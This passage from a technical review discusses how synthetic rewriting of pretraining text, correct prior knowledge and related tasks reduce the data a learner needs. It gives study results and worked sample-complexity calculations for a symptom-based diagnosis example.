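*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports larger gains. Its generators learn to rewrite text so that the result is faithful to the source and covers what the current model has not learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the original. But the generators started from a model trained on other data, and other outside models helped score their output, so it is again unclear how much of the gain came from the small corpus.

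Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoid this problem by training the generator on the same corpus. They searched 10 billion tokens of web text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to generate the second document of a pair from the first, then used it to produce 75 billion tokens of new documents.

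Three training runs of 200 billion tokens each used different combinations of real and synthetic text. Repeating the same real text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Using synthetic text for 75 billion of the tokens and repeated real text for the rest gave 50.0%. Training on 200 billion different real tokens gave 53.2%. The synthetic text therefore achieved 42% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train and run the generator of the synthetic text.

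This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The relations between documents were already in the corpus, but standard training treats each document separately and makes little use of these relations. The generator had no source for facts missing from the corpus, and 15.1% of its documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real documents. For a generator trained on 50 billion tokens, the rate was 8.7%.

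### Prior knowledge

Knowing something about the rule in advance can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *The Role of Prior Information and Computational Power in Machine Learning* (Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera, 2022) describes using prior knowledge as choosing a smaller hypothesis class. For an AND of literals over 100 symptoms, the finite-class formula gave about 2,290 examples with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If a doctor knows which ten symptoms can matter, only 3^10 + 1 rules remain, and 312 examples are enough.

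The knowledge has to be correct. Suppose the true rule is "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", the symptoms are independent coin flips, and the doctor leaves out x₂. Every remaining rule is then wrong on at least 25% of patients, however many examples there are. More generally, Marcondes and colleagues state that a smaller class is better if it adds less error by excluding good rules than it saves by being easier to learn from the available data.

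If nobody knows which ten symptoms matter, a computer can search all 17 trillion sets of ten. But the learner is then choosing among the rules for every set, so the number of examples given by the formula rises to about 920. The search can replace the doctor only if the data contains enough information to identify the right set.

That information can come from related tasks. Suppose there are 100 diseases, each with its own rule, and all the rules use the same ten unknown symptoms. The learner looks for one set of ten that allows it to fit the examples for every disease. By the finite-class argument, applied to all the diseases together, the number of examples needed per disease is

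(ln(3^10 + 1) + (ln(number of sets) + ln(1/δ)) / 100) / ε,

or about 227. This is below 312 because the guarantee now covers only the average error over the diseases. Finding the set adds about 6 examples per disease, compared with about 610 when there is only one disease.

Pretrained language models can provide prior knowledge in a similar way, as one did in Singhal and colleagues' search for programs. But other tasks help only if they are related. If each disease depended on different symptoms, no single set of ten symptoms would fit them all, so more searching would not find one.
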